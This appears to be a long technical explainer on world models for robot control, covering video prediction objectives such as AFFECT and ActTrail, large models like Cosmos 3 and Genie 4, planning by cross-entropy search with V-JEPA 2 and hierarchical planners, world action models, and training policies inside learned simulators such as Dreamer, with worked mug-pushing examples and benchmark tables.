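The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Suppose a hard push leaves the mug near the mark (v = 0.9) half the time and otherwise tips it left or right (v = 0). The expected value of the next state is 0.45. A model that replaces every tip to the right with a tip to the left also gives 0.45, so this error doesn't make planning worse.

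But a model that always predicts one imaginary mug worth 0.45 passes this test too. The requirement rules out such a model only if predictions have to match reality for more value functions. If the engineer later wants the robot to tip mugs to the right, towards a sink, the first of these models would be useless as well. A model trained on a reward that ignores spills would also be useless for safety tests, because its training doesn't require it to represent coffee.

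The reward also provides little information to learn from. A failed 20-step push yields 20 zeros, while the camera records thousands of numbers at every step. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor to MuZero, therefore added a joint-embedding loss and learned from much less play. TD-MPC2, which targets robot control, also combines feature prediction with predictions of reward and value. For a robot with more than one job, this seems more sensible than relying on reward alone.

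### When a sharp video ignores the command

A predictor can have a low training loss even if its predictions don't depend on the robot's commands. This can happen when the recordings show only successes, but the usual video loss makes it more likely even when the data are varied.

One reason is that the command affects few pixels. Suppose predicting a mug in the wrong place makes 200 of an image's 10,000 pixels wrong by 0.5 each, which adds 200 × 0.25 = 50 to the squared error. Removing an error of 0.1 from each of the other 9,800 pixels reduces the squared error by 9,800 × 0.01 = 98. The network can therefore reduce its error more by predicting the bench more accurately than by moving the mug correctly.

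A less obvious reason is that the flow loss is computed on inputs that already contain much of the answer. At τ = 0.1, the network's input is nine parts recorded future to one part noise, so the mug's final position is visible and the network can remove the noise without using the command. *Learning What Actions Change* notes that a prediction made this way would match the recording whether or not the model used the action.

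The paper's remedy is an extra training objective called Action Effect Matching, or AFFECT. The robot plays with objects under a policy trained on human play, while a program adds random noise to the robot's commands and logs the noise. In training, the program checks whether the noise changes the generated videos in the same way as the recorded ones.

Suppose the noise is equally likely to make a push 1 cm longer or 1 cm shorter, and the real mug slides 3 cm after the longer push and 1 cm after the shorter one. The action effect is the average of the product of noise and slide, (1 × 3 − 1 × 1) / 2 = 1.

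| | Slide with +1 cm | Slide with −1 cm | Average slide | Action effect | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded videos | 3 cm | 1 cm | 2 cm | 1 | |
| Model that ignores the command | 2 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm | 0 | 1 |
| Model that responds the wrong way | 1 cm | 3 cm | 2 cm | −1 | 4 |

The average slide is the same in every row, so a loss that compared only averages would not detect either error. The full objective does this for many features of the noise and the video at once:

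L_AFFECT = Σᵢⱼ ( average of gᵢ × [φⱼ(recorded) − φⱼ(generated)] / sᵢⱼ )²

Here gᵢ is a feature of the noise with its expected value subtracted, φⱼ is a feature of the video, and sᵢⱼ is a fixed scale that stops large features from dominating. The features are simple formulas chosen in advance, because features trained together with the model could collapse to a constant, as in joint-embedding models. The program adds this term to the ordinary flow loss. It generates the comparison videos from pure noise to avoid revealing the answer. Generating them takes a lot of compute, so the program does it only at every eighth training step.

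The noise comes from a random-number generator, so it doesn't depend on what is in the mug. It therefore serves the same purpose as the coin toss that decided how hard to push, but only for small changes. If the play policy always pushes full mugs gently, adding a centimetre to the push won't show what a hard push would do.

The researchers tested the method by running policies both inside the models and in the actual environment. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of success rates, where 1 is perfect. DreamDojo is the model that learned from first-person videos of people.

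| Robot | DreamDojo | DreamDojo with AFFECT | Cosmos 3 | Cosmos 3 with AFFECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated UR5e arm | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Real Franka arm | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Real two-armed ALOHA-2 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Each correlation appears to be calculated from only eight pairs of success rates, from four policies on two tasks, so any single figure could easily be off by 0.3. But the correlation improved in all six comparisons, which would be unlikely by chance. When the DreamDojo models chose among candidate actions in simulated pick-and-place tasks, the success rate was 60.0% without the new objective and 68.3% with it, compared with 46.7% for random choice.

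A control experiment supports the explanation. The researchers shuffled the noise records between episodes, so they no longer matched the videos. A measure of the difference between generated and real video then worsened from 284 to 460, whereas correctly matched noise improved it to 256. With only a fifth of the data, matched noise improved the measure only from 405 to 393.

*ActTrail* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) changes what the model has to predict. Before any video is generated, a separate network takes the first image and the next 12 actions and predicts where each of 4,800 points in the image will move. It learns from paths that tracking software found in the training videos, and its loss penalizes errors both in the movement between frames and in the total distance from the start. The network is then frozen, and the video generator, a modified DreamDojo, uses the predicted paths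 to carry visual features from frame to frame. Since the path network never receives any part of the future video, it can't take the shortcut that the flow loss allows.

On recordings of a real robot arm, ActTrail's average error in the position of tracked points was 17.7 pixels, 42% lower than DreamDojo's 30.7. Vid2World, the next-best model, had an error of 22.2 pixels but did better than ActTrail on movement between successive frames. In simulation, ActTrail and DreamDojo scored almost the same. The tracked points in the real recordings were all on the robot, so the 42% reduction is little evidence of how well ActTrail predicts the movement of objects such as mugs.

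The most direct test of whether the predicted videos followed the given actions used 70 simulated starting positions, each with two different action sequences. The researchers checked whether each predicted video was closer to the recording of its own action sequence than to the recording of the other. ActTrail and DreamDojo both scored 93.1%, and Vid2World scored 94.4%. ActTrail predicted the gripper's position more accurately than DreamDojo, with an average error of 4.9 pixels against 5.6.

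The results for real laboratory tasks are more encouraging. People watched the predicted videos of 52 attempts and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. They judged 49 correctly from ActTrail's videos and 43 from DreamDojo's. Four of the six extra correct judgments came from one task, attaching a pipette tip, where a small error in position decides the outcome.

An engineer with a working robot can add noise to its commands and use AFFECT. ActTrail can learn from existing recordings, but if the operator pushed only empty mugs hard, it would learn that hard pushes never cause spills.

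### Large general models

Few robotics groups can afford to train a large video model from scratch, so general models from big companies are important starting points. Cosmos 3, which NVIDIA released at the end of May 2026, is the one most directly aimed at robots. NVIDIA lists robots, autonomous vehicles and factories among its uses (*Cosmos 3*, 2026). NVIDIA says the model combines a network that reasons about a scene with a diffusion-based generator. It comes in versions with 16 and 64 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller version's weights alone take up 32 GB of memory.

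Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports that, according to NVIDIA, the training data included nearly a billion images, 400 million real and synthetic videos, and action data from people and robots. The weights are open, so a laboratory can train the model further on data from its own robot and camera positions. NVIDIA claims that the model ranks first on several public benchmarks and has "state-of-the-art physics accuracy".

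The independent results are weaker. In the AFFECT experiments, Cosmos 3 was trained further on recordings from each robot, but without the new objective its correlations with the actual success rates were only 0.09, 0.43 and 0.30. Zhao and colleagues found that the smaller version predicted gripper motion much better than object motion, which may explain the low correlations, because a policy test depends on whether the object moves.

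In November 2026, NVIDIA released more Cosmos 3 models for interactive simulation. O'Shei describes two of them. Sim-Bimanual predicts future frames directly from 59 joint values of a two-armed robot, so it is a world model in the full sense. With Sim-Transfer, a physics engine calculates the positions and contacts of objects, and the network only turns the result into realistic camera images.

O'Shei considers the second approach far more reliable for testing policies. The claim is convincing for rigid objects, because the network no longer has to learn how they collide. But hand-written equations predict the motion, so coffee and cloth remain as hard to model as they were in the physics engine.

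Google DeepMind's Genie 4 is aimed at a wider audience. Popular AI (2026) dates it to October 27, 2026, in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*. The model generates a scene with sound from a text description or a picture, and people can explore and change the scene in real time. In *Genie 4*, Google DeepMind calls it the company's "most realistic and interactive world model yet". Its appeal for robotics is variety, since an engineer could ask for a thousand different kitchens without building any of them.

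Google DeepMind's robotics experiment shows how far Genie 4 is from being a robot simulator. A language model, Gemini 4 Argon, plans a multi-step task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the scene. The company says this "unlocks an infinite playground for robotics simulations". But a caption such as "pick up the mug" contains no motor commands, so an engineer couldn't use this experiment to choose between two grasps.

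Google DeepMind also acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift, and that Genie 4 supports only about a minute of continuous interaction. A minute is long enough to simulate a two-second push, but drift can matter even in a short rollout. Popular AI lists examples that viewers noticed in the company's footage, including a castle tower that changes from square to round and a motorcyclist who gains a helmet. It also notes that the launch examples include no reproducible comparison with measured motion. Until someone makes such a comparison, Genie 4 is more useful to roboticists as a source of varied scenes than as a predictor of what a push will do.

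## Choosing actions with the model while the robot runs

In model predictive control, the robot carries out the first action of the best plan and then plans again. Many systems find that plan by random search:

1. The program samples several hundred action sequences.
2. The world model predicts where each sequence would lead.
3. The program scores each prediction by its distance from the goal.
4. It shifts the sampler towards the sequences with the best scores and returns to the first step. It stops after a fixed number of rounds.

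The usual way to do this is the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s for simulating rare events.

### The cross-entropy method on one push

Suppose the mug is 3 cm short of the mark and the fingertip is 1 cm behind the mug. For simplicity, the plan is a single push, and the program chooses only the push's length. The sampler starts as a bell curve with a mean of 2 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the program draws six candidate lengths from it.

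| Push | Predicted slide of the mug | Predicted distance from the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 0 cm | 3.0 cm |
| 1.0 cm | 0 cm | 3.0 cm |
| 2.0 cm | 1.0 cm | 2.0 cm |
| 2.5 cm | 1.5 cm | 1.5 cm |
| 3.5 cm | 2.5 cm | 0.5 cm |
| 5.0 cm | 4.0 cm | 1.0 cm |

The program keeps the best two, 3.5 and 5.0 cm, and fits a new bell curve to them, with a mean of 4.25 cm and a standard deviation of 0.75 cm. In the second round it draws 3.4, 3.9, 4.1, 4.4, 4.8 and 5.1 cm. The best two are 3.9 and 4.1 cm, so the mean becomes 4.0 cm and the standard deviation 0.1 cm. The correct push is 4 cm. No one entered the gap behind the mug into the program, but the model's predictions accounted for it.

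For a plan of 20 pushes, the sampler has a separate mean and standard deviation for each push, and the program updates them all from the best complete sequences. In each round, the model makes one prediction for every push in every candidate sequence. With 800 candidates, ten rounds and a horizon of 20 pushes, that is 160,000 predictions before the robot moves.

*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) points out that the score usually depends only on how close the last predicted state is to the goal. An action sequence can therefore score best because the model wrongly predicts an impossible jump along the way. *ACID* adds a check that uses an inverse dynamics model to test whether the planned actions are consistent with the predicted changes.

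### V-JEPA 2

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used this kind of search to control real robot arms. They trained their model at Meta in two stages.

The first stage trained a billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. The training program hid patches of each clip and used a joint-embedding loss to measure errors in predicting the hidden patches' features. The videos included no record of actions.

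In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video from DROID, a public dataset in which people steer a Franka arm by remote control. Using four-second clips, the predictor learned to predict the features of the next frame from the earlier frames, the position of the gripper and the action. Part of its loss came from two-step rollouts, which trained it to continue from its own predictions. The recordings included failures, and the training used no rewards or task labels. The resulting model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

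The researchers calculated each action from the gripper's measured movement rather than the operator's command, so the actions may reveal part of the outcome, as logged finger positions do.

An engineer sets the goal by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The planner encodes the photograph and uses the cross-entropy method to search for actions whose predicted outcome has features closest to those of the photograph. It limits each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones are rare in the training data. The robot makes one movement, and then the planner plans again.

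Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID. They used one uncalibrated camera in each and collected no new training data. For comparison, they tested Octo, a vision-language-action model that also accepts goal images, after training it further on DROID. Each result in the table comes from 20 trials.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
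| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Oddly, the robot succeeded more often at picking up and placing an object than at grasping alone, probably because the researchers gave the planner three goal photographs for pick-and-place and only one for grasping. The three photographs showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final position. The planner pursued each for a fixed number of steps, 18 in total.

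With V-JEPA 2-AC, the planner took 16 seconds to choose each action, so 18 actions took nearly five minutes. It took four minutes per action, and more than an hour per attempt, with an early version of NVIDIA's Cosmos video model. In the laboratory where the researchers compared the two, Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. The search may explain part of the difference in success, because the planner tried 800 candidates per round with V-JEPA 2-AC and 80 with Cosmos. Based on these times and candidate counts, a single prediction took about 2 milliseconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 with Cosmos.

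The system is sensitive to the camera's position because it has to work out from the image which way the arm will move, and the base of the arm is often out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In one reaching test, the best-scoring action pointed in the right direction but was about 5 cm long instead of the correct 10 cm. Replanning makes up for a short step when the robot only has to reach a point, but a grasp leaves less room for error. An operator must also provide a photograph of the goal, although a written instruction would often be more convenient.

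### What DINO-WM and TD-MPC2 changed

DINO-WM (2024) had already used a frozen encoder to plan towards goal images in simulation. It took its features from DINOv2, a network trained on still images, and trained only the predictor. Because it needed no rewards, the same model could plan towards any goal that could be shown in an image. V-JEPA 2 extended this approach to features learned from video and to real robot arms.

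TD-MPC2 (2024) instead plans only a few steps ahead and uses a learned value function to estimate the reward still to come. Suppose the robot gets a reward only when the mug reaches the mark, 20 steps away. Every three-step plan then scores zero, so the planner can't tell which is better. Adding the estimated value of each plan's last predicted state gives higher scores to plans that bring the mug closer. A learned policy also proposes some of the candidate plans, so the search doesn't start from random actions alone. But the value function needs rewards to learn from and covers only the tasks that supplied them, whereas DINO-WM needs only a new photograph for a new task.

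### Why search fails on long tasks

If a robot can push in ten directions, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three pushes and 10²⁰ sequences of 20. The cross-entropy method tries only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so its chance of finding a good one falls as the plan gets longer. Prediction errors also tend to grow as the rollout gets longer.

The search can fail even on fairly short tasks. Suppose the photograph shows a cup at the far end of the bench with the gripper above it. If the gripper is already there but the cup is not, moving away to fetch the cup initially makes the scene look less like the photograph. A planner that can't look far enough ahead to predict the cup's arrival leaves the gripper where it is. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), V-JEPA 2-AC failed all 100 pick-and-place attempts when given only the final photograph.

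The paper's remedy, called HWM, adds a second world model that predicts further ahead in larger steps. A search with this model finds an intermediate state on the way to the goal, and a search with the original model finds the movements that lead there. Given one photograph, the robot now succeeded in 70% of attempts with a cup and 60% with a box. The vision-language-action model π0.5 achieved 68% and 36%, which makes it a much stronger competitor than Octo. It received a written instruction instead of a photograph, so the results are not exactly comparable.

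### How ID-WM splits the problem

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, also plan at two levels, but their system, ID-WM, has no large-scale actions. Its upper model is a diffusion model that receives the current state and generates a state the robot could reach within a few steps. The version of diffusion they use always turns the same starting noise into the same state. The planner can therefore search over noise in place of actions:

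1. The upper search looks for five noise vectors that produce a chain of states ending near the goal. These states are the subgoals.
2. The lower search uses an ordinary world model to find actions that lead to the nearest subgoal, and the robot carries them out.
3. The planner observes the new state and repeats the lower search for each remaining subgoal. It then plans a new chain if the robot hasn't reached the goal.

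For a mug 20 cm from the mark, the upper search might choose positions at 5, 10, 15 and 20 cm, and the lower search would find five pushes to reach each one. Neither search has to choose more than five positions or pushes at once. The robot also observes the real mug after every five pushes, which limits how far the lower model's errors can grow.

Unusual noise can make the upper model generate a state that the robot can't reach. The search would favour such a state if it were near the goal, so the score includes a penalty for noise outside the normal range.

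Over six simulated settings, the average success rate was 96% for ID-WM, 41% for a single-level planner and 69% for goal-conditioned imitation, which copies the recorded action that led towards a given goal. Zhou and colleagues report a 135% gain over single-level planning and a 38.5% gain over other types of method. They do not say how they calculated the 135% figure, but both gains match the relative differences between these averages.

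| Setting | Imitation | Single-level planning | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a medium-sized maze | 80% | 97% | 99% |
| Passing through a door in a wall | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Push-T, fixed goal | 100% | 19% | 100% |
| Push-T, random goals | 21% | 21% | 77% |
| Push-T with augmented data, fixed goal | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Push-T with augmented data, random goals | 15% | 10% | 100% |

Almost all of the gain over single-level planning comes from Push-T, where the agent must push a T-shaped block into position and then move to its own target. The augmented data were shifted and rotated copies of the recordings. The other baselines were HIQL, which learns a hierarchical policy from recorded data, and two planners that use diffusion to generate whole trajectories. All these models received exact coordinates instead of camera images.

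With the extra level, ID-WM took 53 seconds to reach a goal, compared with 17 for the single-level planner. When Zhou and colleagues gave the single-level planner three times as many chances to replan, its success rate on random Push-T goals rose only from 21% to 28%, so extra computing time does not explain the gain. Success also depends heavily on the spacing of the subgoals. In a test with augmented data, the success rate was 96% with five subgoals five steps apart, but 6% with 25 subgoals one step apart.

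The results from camera images are weaker. With random goals, ID-WM succeeded in 26% of attempts, compared with 2% for HWM and 0% for DINO-WM. When the goal was 75 steps away, the success rates were 50%, 14% and 0%. But HWM's own paper reports 61% for HWM and 17% for DINO-WM at the same distance. Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild HWM because its code was not public, and their tests may have been harder. The evidence for planning at two levels is strong, but it doesn't show that ID-WM does this better than HWM. HWM has also worked on a real robot, while ID-WM has no real-robot results.

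### Predicting the scene and the actions together

A world action model, which generates the robot's next actions and the future scene from a camera image and an instruction, avoids most or all of this search. A planner built on a world model compares thousands of actions, while a world action model can produce one plan directly, as a policy does. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, classify it as a policy for this reason. Their tutorial describes four designs:

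| Design | What happens while the robot runs | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine, then execute | A video model generates the future, and another network works out the actions that would produce it | The video model can learn from videos without recorded actions | Errors in the video lead to wrong actions |
| Actions from video features | An action network reads the video model's internal features before it has finished a video | Much less computing | No picture for an engineer to check |
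| Joint generation | One network generates the video and the actions together | The actions and the predicted future are more likely to agree | It needs robot data with recorded actions, and has to learn two difficult tasks at once |
| Video prediction as extra training | Only the action part runs | No delay from generating video | The robot doesn't use a predicted future to choose its actions |

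The last design is a world model only in a loose sense, because it works just like a vision-language-action model while the robot runs. Any benefit comes from what the network learned during training.

Generating a future along with an action is also different from predicting what the action will cause. If a joint model is trained on the recordings of the operator who knew which mugs were full, it will sometimes generate a hard push for a full mug and a video in which nothing spills. An engineer can't use such a model to predict what a different push would do unless its developers also trained it to accept a chosen action as input.

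### GR00T 2 and VPP2

The main argument for world action models is that they can learn from ordinary video, so they should cope with more new situations than vision-language-action models. Most of the recent evidence for this comes from the models' developers.

NVIDIA announced GR00T 2 in November 2026. The model uses a single diffusion network to generate video and actions together. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives NVIDIA's figures for the training data: about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of remotely controlled robots. According to NVIDIA, adding more human video raised the model's average progress on 72 real tasks from 50% to 70%.

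NVIDIA also tested the model on 50 tasks that the robot had not performed before. Docca writes that the robot completed 40 of them at least once without a demonstration. That count would include a task the robot completed only once in ten attempts, and 易 reports an average success rate of 40%. NVIDIA says that this rate rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. Five demonstrations took less than three minutes to record.

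The model can also learn a task without demonstrations from the robot itself. In a chemistry task, NVIDIA's robot learned to line a funnel with filter paper and wet the paper, and it succeeded 65% of the time. All the demonstrations of this task came from humans, but the robot also needed general data on its own movements.

VPP2, from the Chinese company Robotera, starts from a general video generator with 14 billion parameters. The developers train it on captioned videos of robots and people to predict complete events, such as a whole grasp. They then adapt it to generate an eight-second clip in a single step, and a smaller network turns the prediction into movements. VPP2 is closest to the design that derives actions from video features.

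Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026) reports the developers' results from a real two-armed robot. VPP2 succeeded in 58.5% of attempts at ten types of task without task-specific training, compared with 40% for π0.5, and did better on nine of the ten. The article notes that the test included only one competitor and that nobody had independently confirmed the figures.

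Even if these results are correct, they don't show that predicting video caused the improvement. VPP2 and π0.5 learned from different data and have different networks, and *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) attributes the gains to predicting whole events with detailed captions. A fair test would compare two policies of the same size, trained on the same robot data, with only one also learning to predict the scene. NVIDIA's experiment with different amounts of human video comes closer, because it changed one thing at a time. It shows that human video helps a world action model, but not that a vision-language-action model would have gained less from the same video, which it could learn from by using latent actions, for example.

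General-purpose AI models are now strong competitors. In October, Robotera claimed first place on RoboDojo, a benchmark of two-armed tasks, with an average success rate of 32.3% in simulation, and reported 22.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A month later, according to 易, Anthropic announced a score of 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo's two-armed tasks. The scores may not be comparable, but they make it hard to argue that a robot needs a network designed to predict video. World action models are faster, though. On another benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% but took 18.6 seconds for each response, while the fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.12 seconds to predict its actions.

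### When search is worth its delay

A mug stays where it is between pushes, so a robot can spend 16 seconds planning the next one. But if the mug starts to tip, it will fall over long before the robot finishes planning. VPP2 takes about 0.22 seconds to produce a group of actions, which is fast enough to react to many changes. Commands are 0.1 seconds apart, though, so the robot has to carry out several actions from each prediction.

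Speed matters less if the policy has never learned the task. On Push-T, imitation reached the fixed goal every time, so a planner could not have improved its success rate. With random goals, imitation succeeded in 15–21% of attempts, and ID-WM's search raised this to 77–100%. Search is therefore likely to help most when the goals change often and the recordings cover the effects of the actions but not the particular task.

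It takes less computation to let a policy propose a few actions and use a world model only to choose among them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *EmbodiedSkills* with five proposals at a time. Three separately trained models predicted the outcome of each proposal, and the program took their disagreement into account when it compared the proposals' scores. The success rate rose on three sets of simulated tasks, from 76.3% to 78.6%, from 33.9% to 36.8%, and from 77.1% to 77.9%.

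These gains are surprisingly small. If each of five proposals had an independent 76% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time, and a program with a perfect model would pick it. But a policy that misjudges the position of a mug will probably make the same mistake in all five proposals, and then the program will fail whichever one it picks, however accurate the model is. The program has to consider actions that the policy would not propose, which requires the long search again.

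Search can also be worthwhile when a mistake would be serious, provided the model predicts it. Engineers who only want to block dangerous actions can use a safety filter instead of planning every movement.

Doing most of the computation before the robot starts can also reduce the delay. Assran and colleagues suggest training a policy inside the world model and starting the search from the policy's actions. If the policy becomes good enough, the robot may not need to search at all.

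## Training a policy inside the model

A policy trained inside the model learns from predicted steps and stores what it learns in its network. On the real robot, it can then choose each action with one quick calculation, whereas a planner has to search again every time.

Training a policy inside a world model resembles training it in a physics engine, with two added difficulties. A learned simulator often has no list of object positions that a program could use to check whether the policy succeeded, and its predictions tend to get worse as a rollout gets longer.

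### One round of practice

The Dreamer agents made the following procedure popular:

1. The program picks a moment from the recordings and encodes it as a latent state.
2. The policy chooses an action and the model predicts the next latent state. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps, often 16.
3. A reward predictor, trained on recorded rewards, scores each step.
4. A second network, the critic, estimates the total reward still to come from each state. The program combines these estimates with the scores to get a return for every step.
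5. The program trains the critic to predict the returns. It also makes an action more likely if its return was higher than the critic expected, and less likely if it was lower.

Short rollouts that start from recorded states stay close to situations in the model's training data. A single graphics card can process about 16,000 predicted latent states at once. In most versions, the robot also runs the latest policy occasionally, and the program adds the new recordings to the training data.

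Training the policy must leave the world model unchanged. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) warn in *DayDreamer* that the model's predictions would otherwise become incorrect and too optimistic. If training could change the model, the easiest way to raise the predicted reward for pushing a mug onto a mark would be to make the model predict that every push succeeds.

### Computing the return

The critic lets a short rollout take account of rewards that come after its end. Dreamer combines the critic's estimates with the predicted rewards in a formula called the λ-return:

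Vₜ = rₜ + γ × [ (1 − λ) × v(sₜ₊₁) + λ × Vₜ₊₁ ]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward for step t, v(s) is the critic's estimate for state s, γ is the discount, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The return after the last step is the critic's estimate for the final state.

Suppose a rollout consists of three pushes, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. The mug doesn't reach the mark in that time, so it earns no reward for success. The engineer has also set a penalty of 0.1 for making the mug wobble, and the second push does so. The critic's estimates for the four states, from start to finish, are 0.45, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80. The program works backwards from the last push:

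V₂ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.720

V₁ = −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.720) = 0.449

V₀ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.449) = 0.382

Subtracting the critic's estimate before each push gives advantages of −0.068 for the first push, +0.049 for the second and +0.220 for the third. Training therefore makes the first push less likely and the other two more likely. The second push has a positive advantage despite its penalty because it left the mug in a better position.

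With λ = 0, each return depends on one predicted reward and the critic's next estimate. With λ = 1, it adds up all the predicted rewards and uses the critic only at the end. A lower λ gives more weight to the critic's estimates, which are inaccurate early in training, and a higher λ gives more weight to the later steps of the rollout, where the model is least accurate. DreamerV3 discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 231 steps away still counts for half its value, although the rollout covers only 16 steps.

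### Sampled scores or gradients through the model

There are two common ways to calculate how the policy should change. The first uses only the sampled actions and their scores. For each step, the program reduces this loss:

−ln π(aₜ | sₜ) × (Vₜ − v(sₜ))

It treats the advantage in brackets as a fixed number. This works for any kind of action and any reward, including a yes or no. But you can't tell from an advantage of +0.220 whether a slightly longer push would have been better, so the program needs many rollouts to determine this.

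The second method passes gradients through the model. The model, the reward predictor and the critic are all networks, so the program can calculate how the return would change if a push were slightly longer. It can then use a single rollout to work out which way to adjust every push.

The method relies on the model's slopes, which can be poor even when its predictions are good. If the fingertip stops short of the mug, a slightly longer push changes nothing, so the slope is zero, although a push 1 cm longer might move the mug. Errors in the slopes also multiply along the rollout. In the earlier example of an unstable push, each step multiplied the mug's deviation by 1.10, but the model had learned 1.12. The calculated effect of the first push is then a third too large after 16 steps and six times its true size after 100.

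Wu and colleagues passed gradients through the model for robots with continuous actions and used sampled scores for robots with discrete actions. DreamerV3 uses sampled scores for both.

### From a real robot to recorded data alone

DayDreamer applied the second version of Dreamer to four physical robots, without a physics engine or demonstrations. A four-legged robot started on its back. It rolled over within five minutes, stood up 20 minutes later, and walked after about an hour. The researchers then pushed it with a pole, and it learned in ten minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

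At 20 commands a second, a robot takes 72,000 actions in an hour, fewer than in one round of training with 4,096 simulated mugs. In the same time, SAC, an algorithm without a world model, learned only to roll over. The walking result comes from a single training run, though, which used a hand-written reward formula with five terms. People also had to move the robot when it reached the end of the available space.

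A robot arm learned from camera images to move balls between two bins. It earned 1 point for grasping a ball and 10 for dropping it in the other bin, and lost 1 for dropping it in the same bin. Within eight hours it was moving 2.5 balls a minute, which Wu and colleagues describe as close to human performance. Two algorithms without a world model learned only to pick balls up and drop them in the same bin.

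DreamerV3 showed that the method could work on many tasks without retuning. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues used one configuration for more than 150 tasks in games and simulations, and outperformed specialised algorithms. The best-known task was finding diamonds in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game found a diamond within 100 million steps, without human data. Training took nine days on one graphics card, according to the 2023 preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*.

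That number of steps corresponds to 58 days of play, which would be too long for most robots. In the preprint's tests of different training signals, DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its inputs, and less on predicting rewards and values. This is some evidence against world models that predict only what affects the reward.

Dreamer 4 doesn't need to play Minecraft during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They first trained a transformer to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They then added a policy that imitates the players and a reward predictor trained on events logged in the recordings. Finally, they froze the model and had the policy practise inside it.

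Two details of the training guard against overly optimistic predictions. Half of the sequences in the later training led to completing a task, and the program did not train the video predictions on those. The part of the network that predicts the scene also had no access to the agent's current task. Otherwise, it might have learned that players who want iron usually get it, and predicted success whatever the agent did.

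During the practice phase, the policy's loss uses only the sign of each advantage, so tasks with large rewards don't dominate those with small ones. The three pushes above would count as one minus and two pluses. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the one that imitates the players.

Hafner and colleagues then ran Dreamer 4 in the actual game for 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. A vision-language-action model trained on the same recordings made the pickaxe in 11% and found no diamonds. Dreamer 4 already imitated better than this model before it practised, so practice was not the only difference between them. Practice then made Dreamer 4 more successful and faster.

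People playing inside the world model completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with five in the best previous model. With recorded actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model achieved 85% of the benefit of having them for every hour, on one measure of image accuracy.

Dreamer 4 needed much more computing power, with training running on between 256 and 1,024 of Google's TPU chips. Its memory is only 9.6 seconds long. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview that now also covers Dreamer 4, lists slower sampling as its main drawback compared with earlier versions. For robotics, the bigger limitation is that nobody trained a robot policy in these experiments. The researchers trained the world model on robot recordings, and people steered the simulated arm to lift objects and turn over a bowl.

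### A learned simulator for walking

In *Robotic World Model* (2025), Li, Krause and Hutter at ETH Zurich trained policies on much longer rollouts and ran them on two real robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. Their model predicts joint angles, speeds and similar measurements rather than images. It takes the last 32 steps as input, and during training it predicts eight steps ahead, with each prediction fed back in as input for the next.

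A policy then practises inside the world model for 100 steps at a time. It learns with PPO, which uses sampled scores and limits how much each update can change the policy. The program computes the reward for speed by comparing the body's predicted speed with the commanded speed, so it doesn't need a learned predictor for that reward.

| | Learned simulator | Physics engine |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of experience | 6 million | 250 million |
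| Training time | 50 minutes for the model and 5 for the policy | 10 minutes |
| Score for following speed commands on the real robot | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The learned simulator needed about 2% of the data for the same result but took more than five times as long. The 6 million steps also came from a physics engine, so the experiment doesn't show that a real robot could have supplied them. At 50 steps a second, a real robot would have needed 33 hours of walking, including falls. Li and colleagues acknowledge that well-tuned training in an accurate physics engine still produces better policies, and they recommend their method for cases where no good engine exists.

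The method compares more favourably with other ways of learning in a model. SHAC, which passes gradients through the model, produced chaotic movements, and the recordings of those movements then made the model worse. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the abrupt changes when a foot touches the ground. DreamerV3 made some progress but also failed to produce a policy that could run on the robots, possibly in part because its rollouts were shorter.

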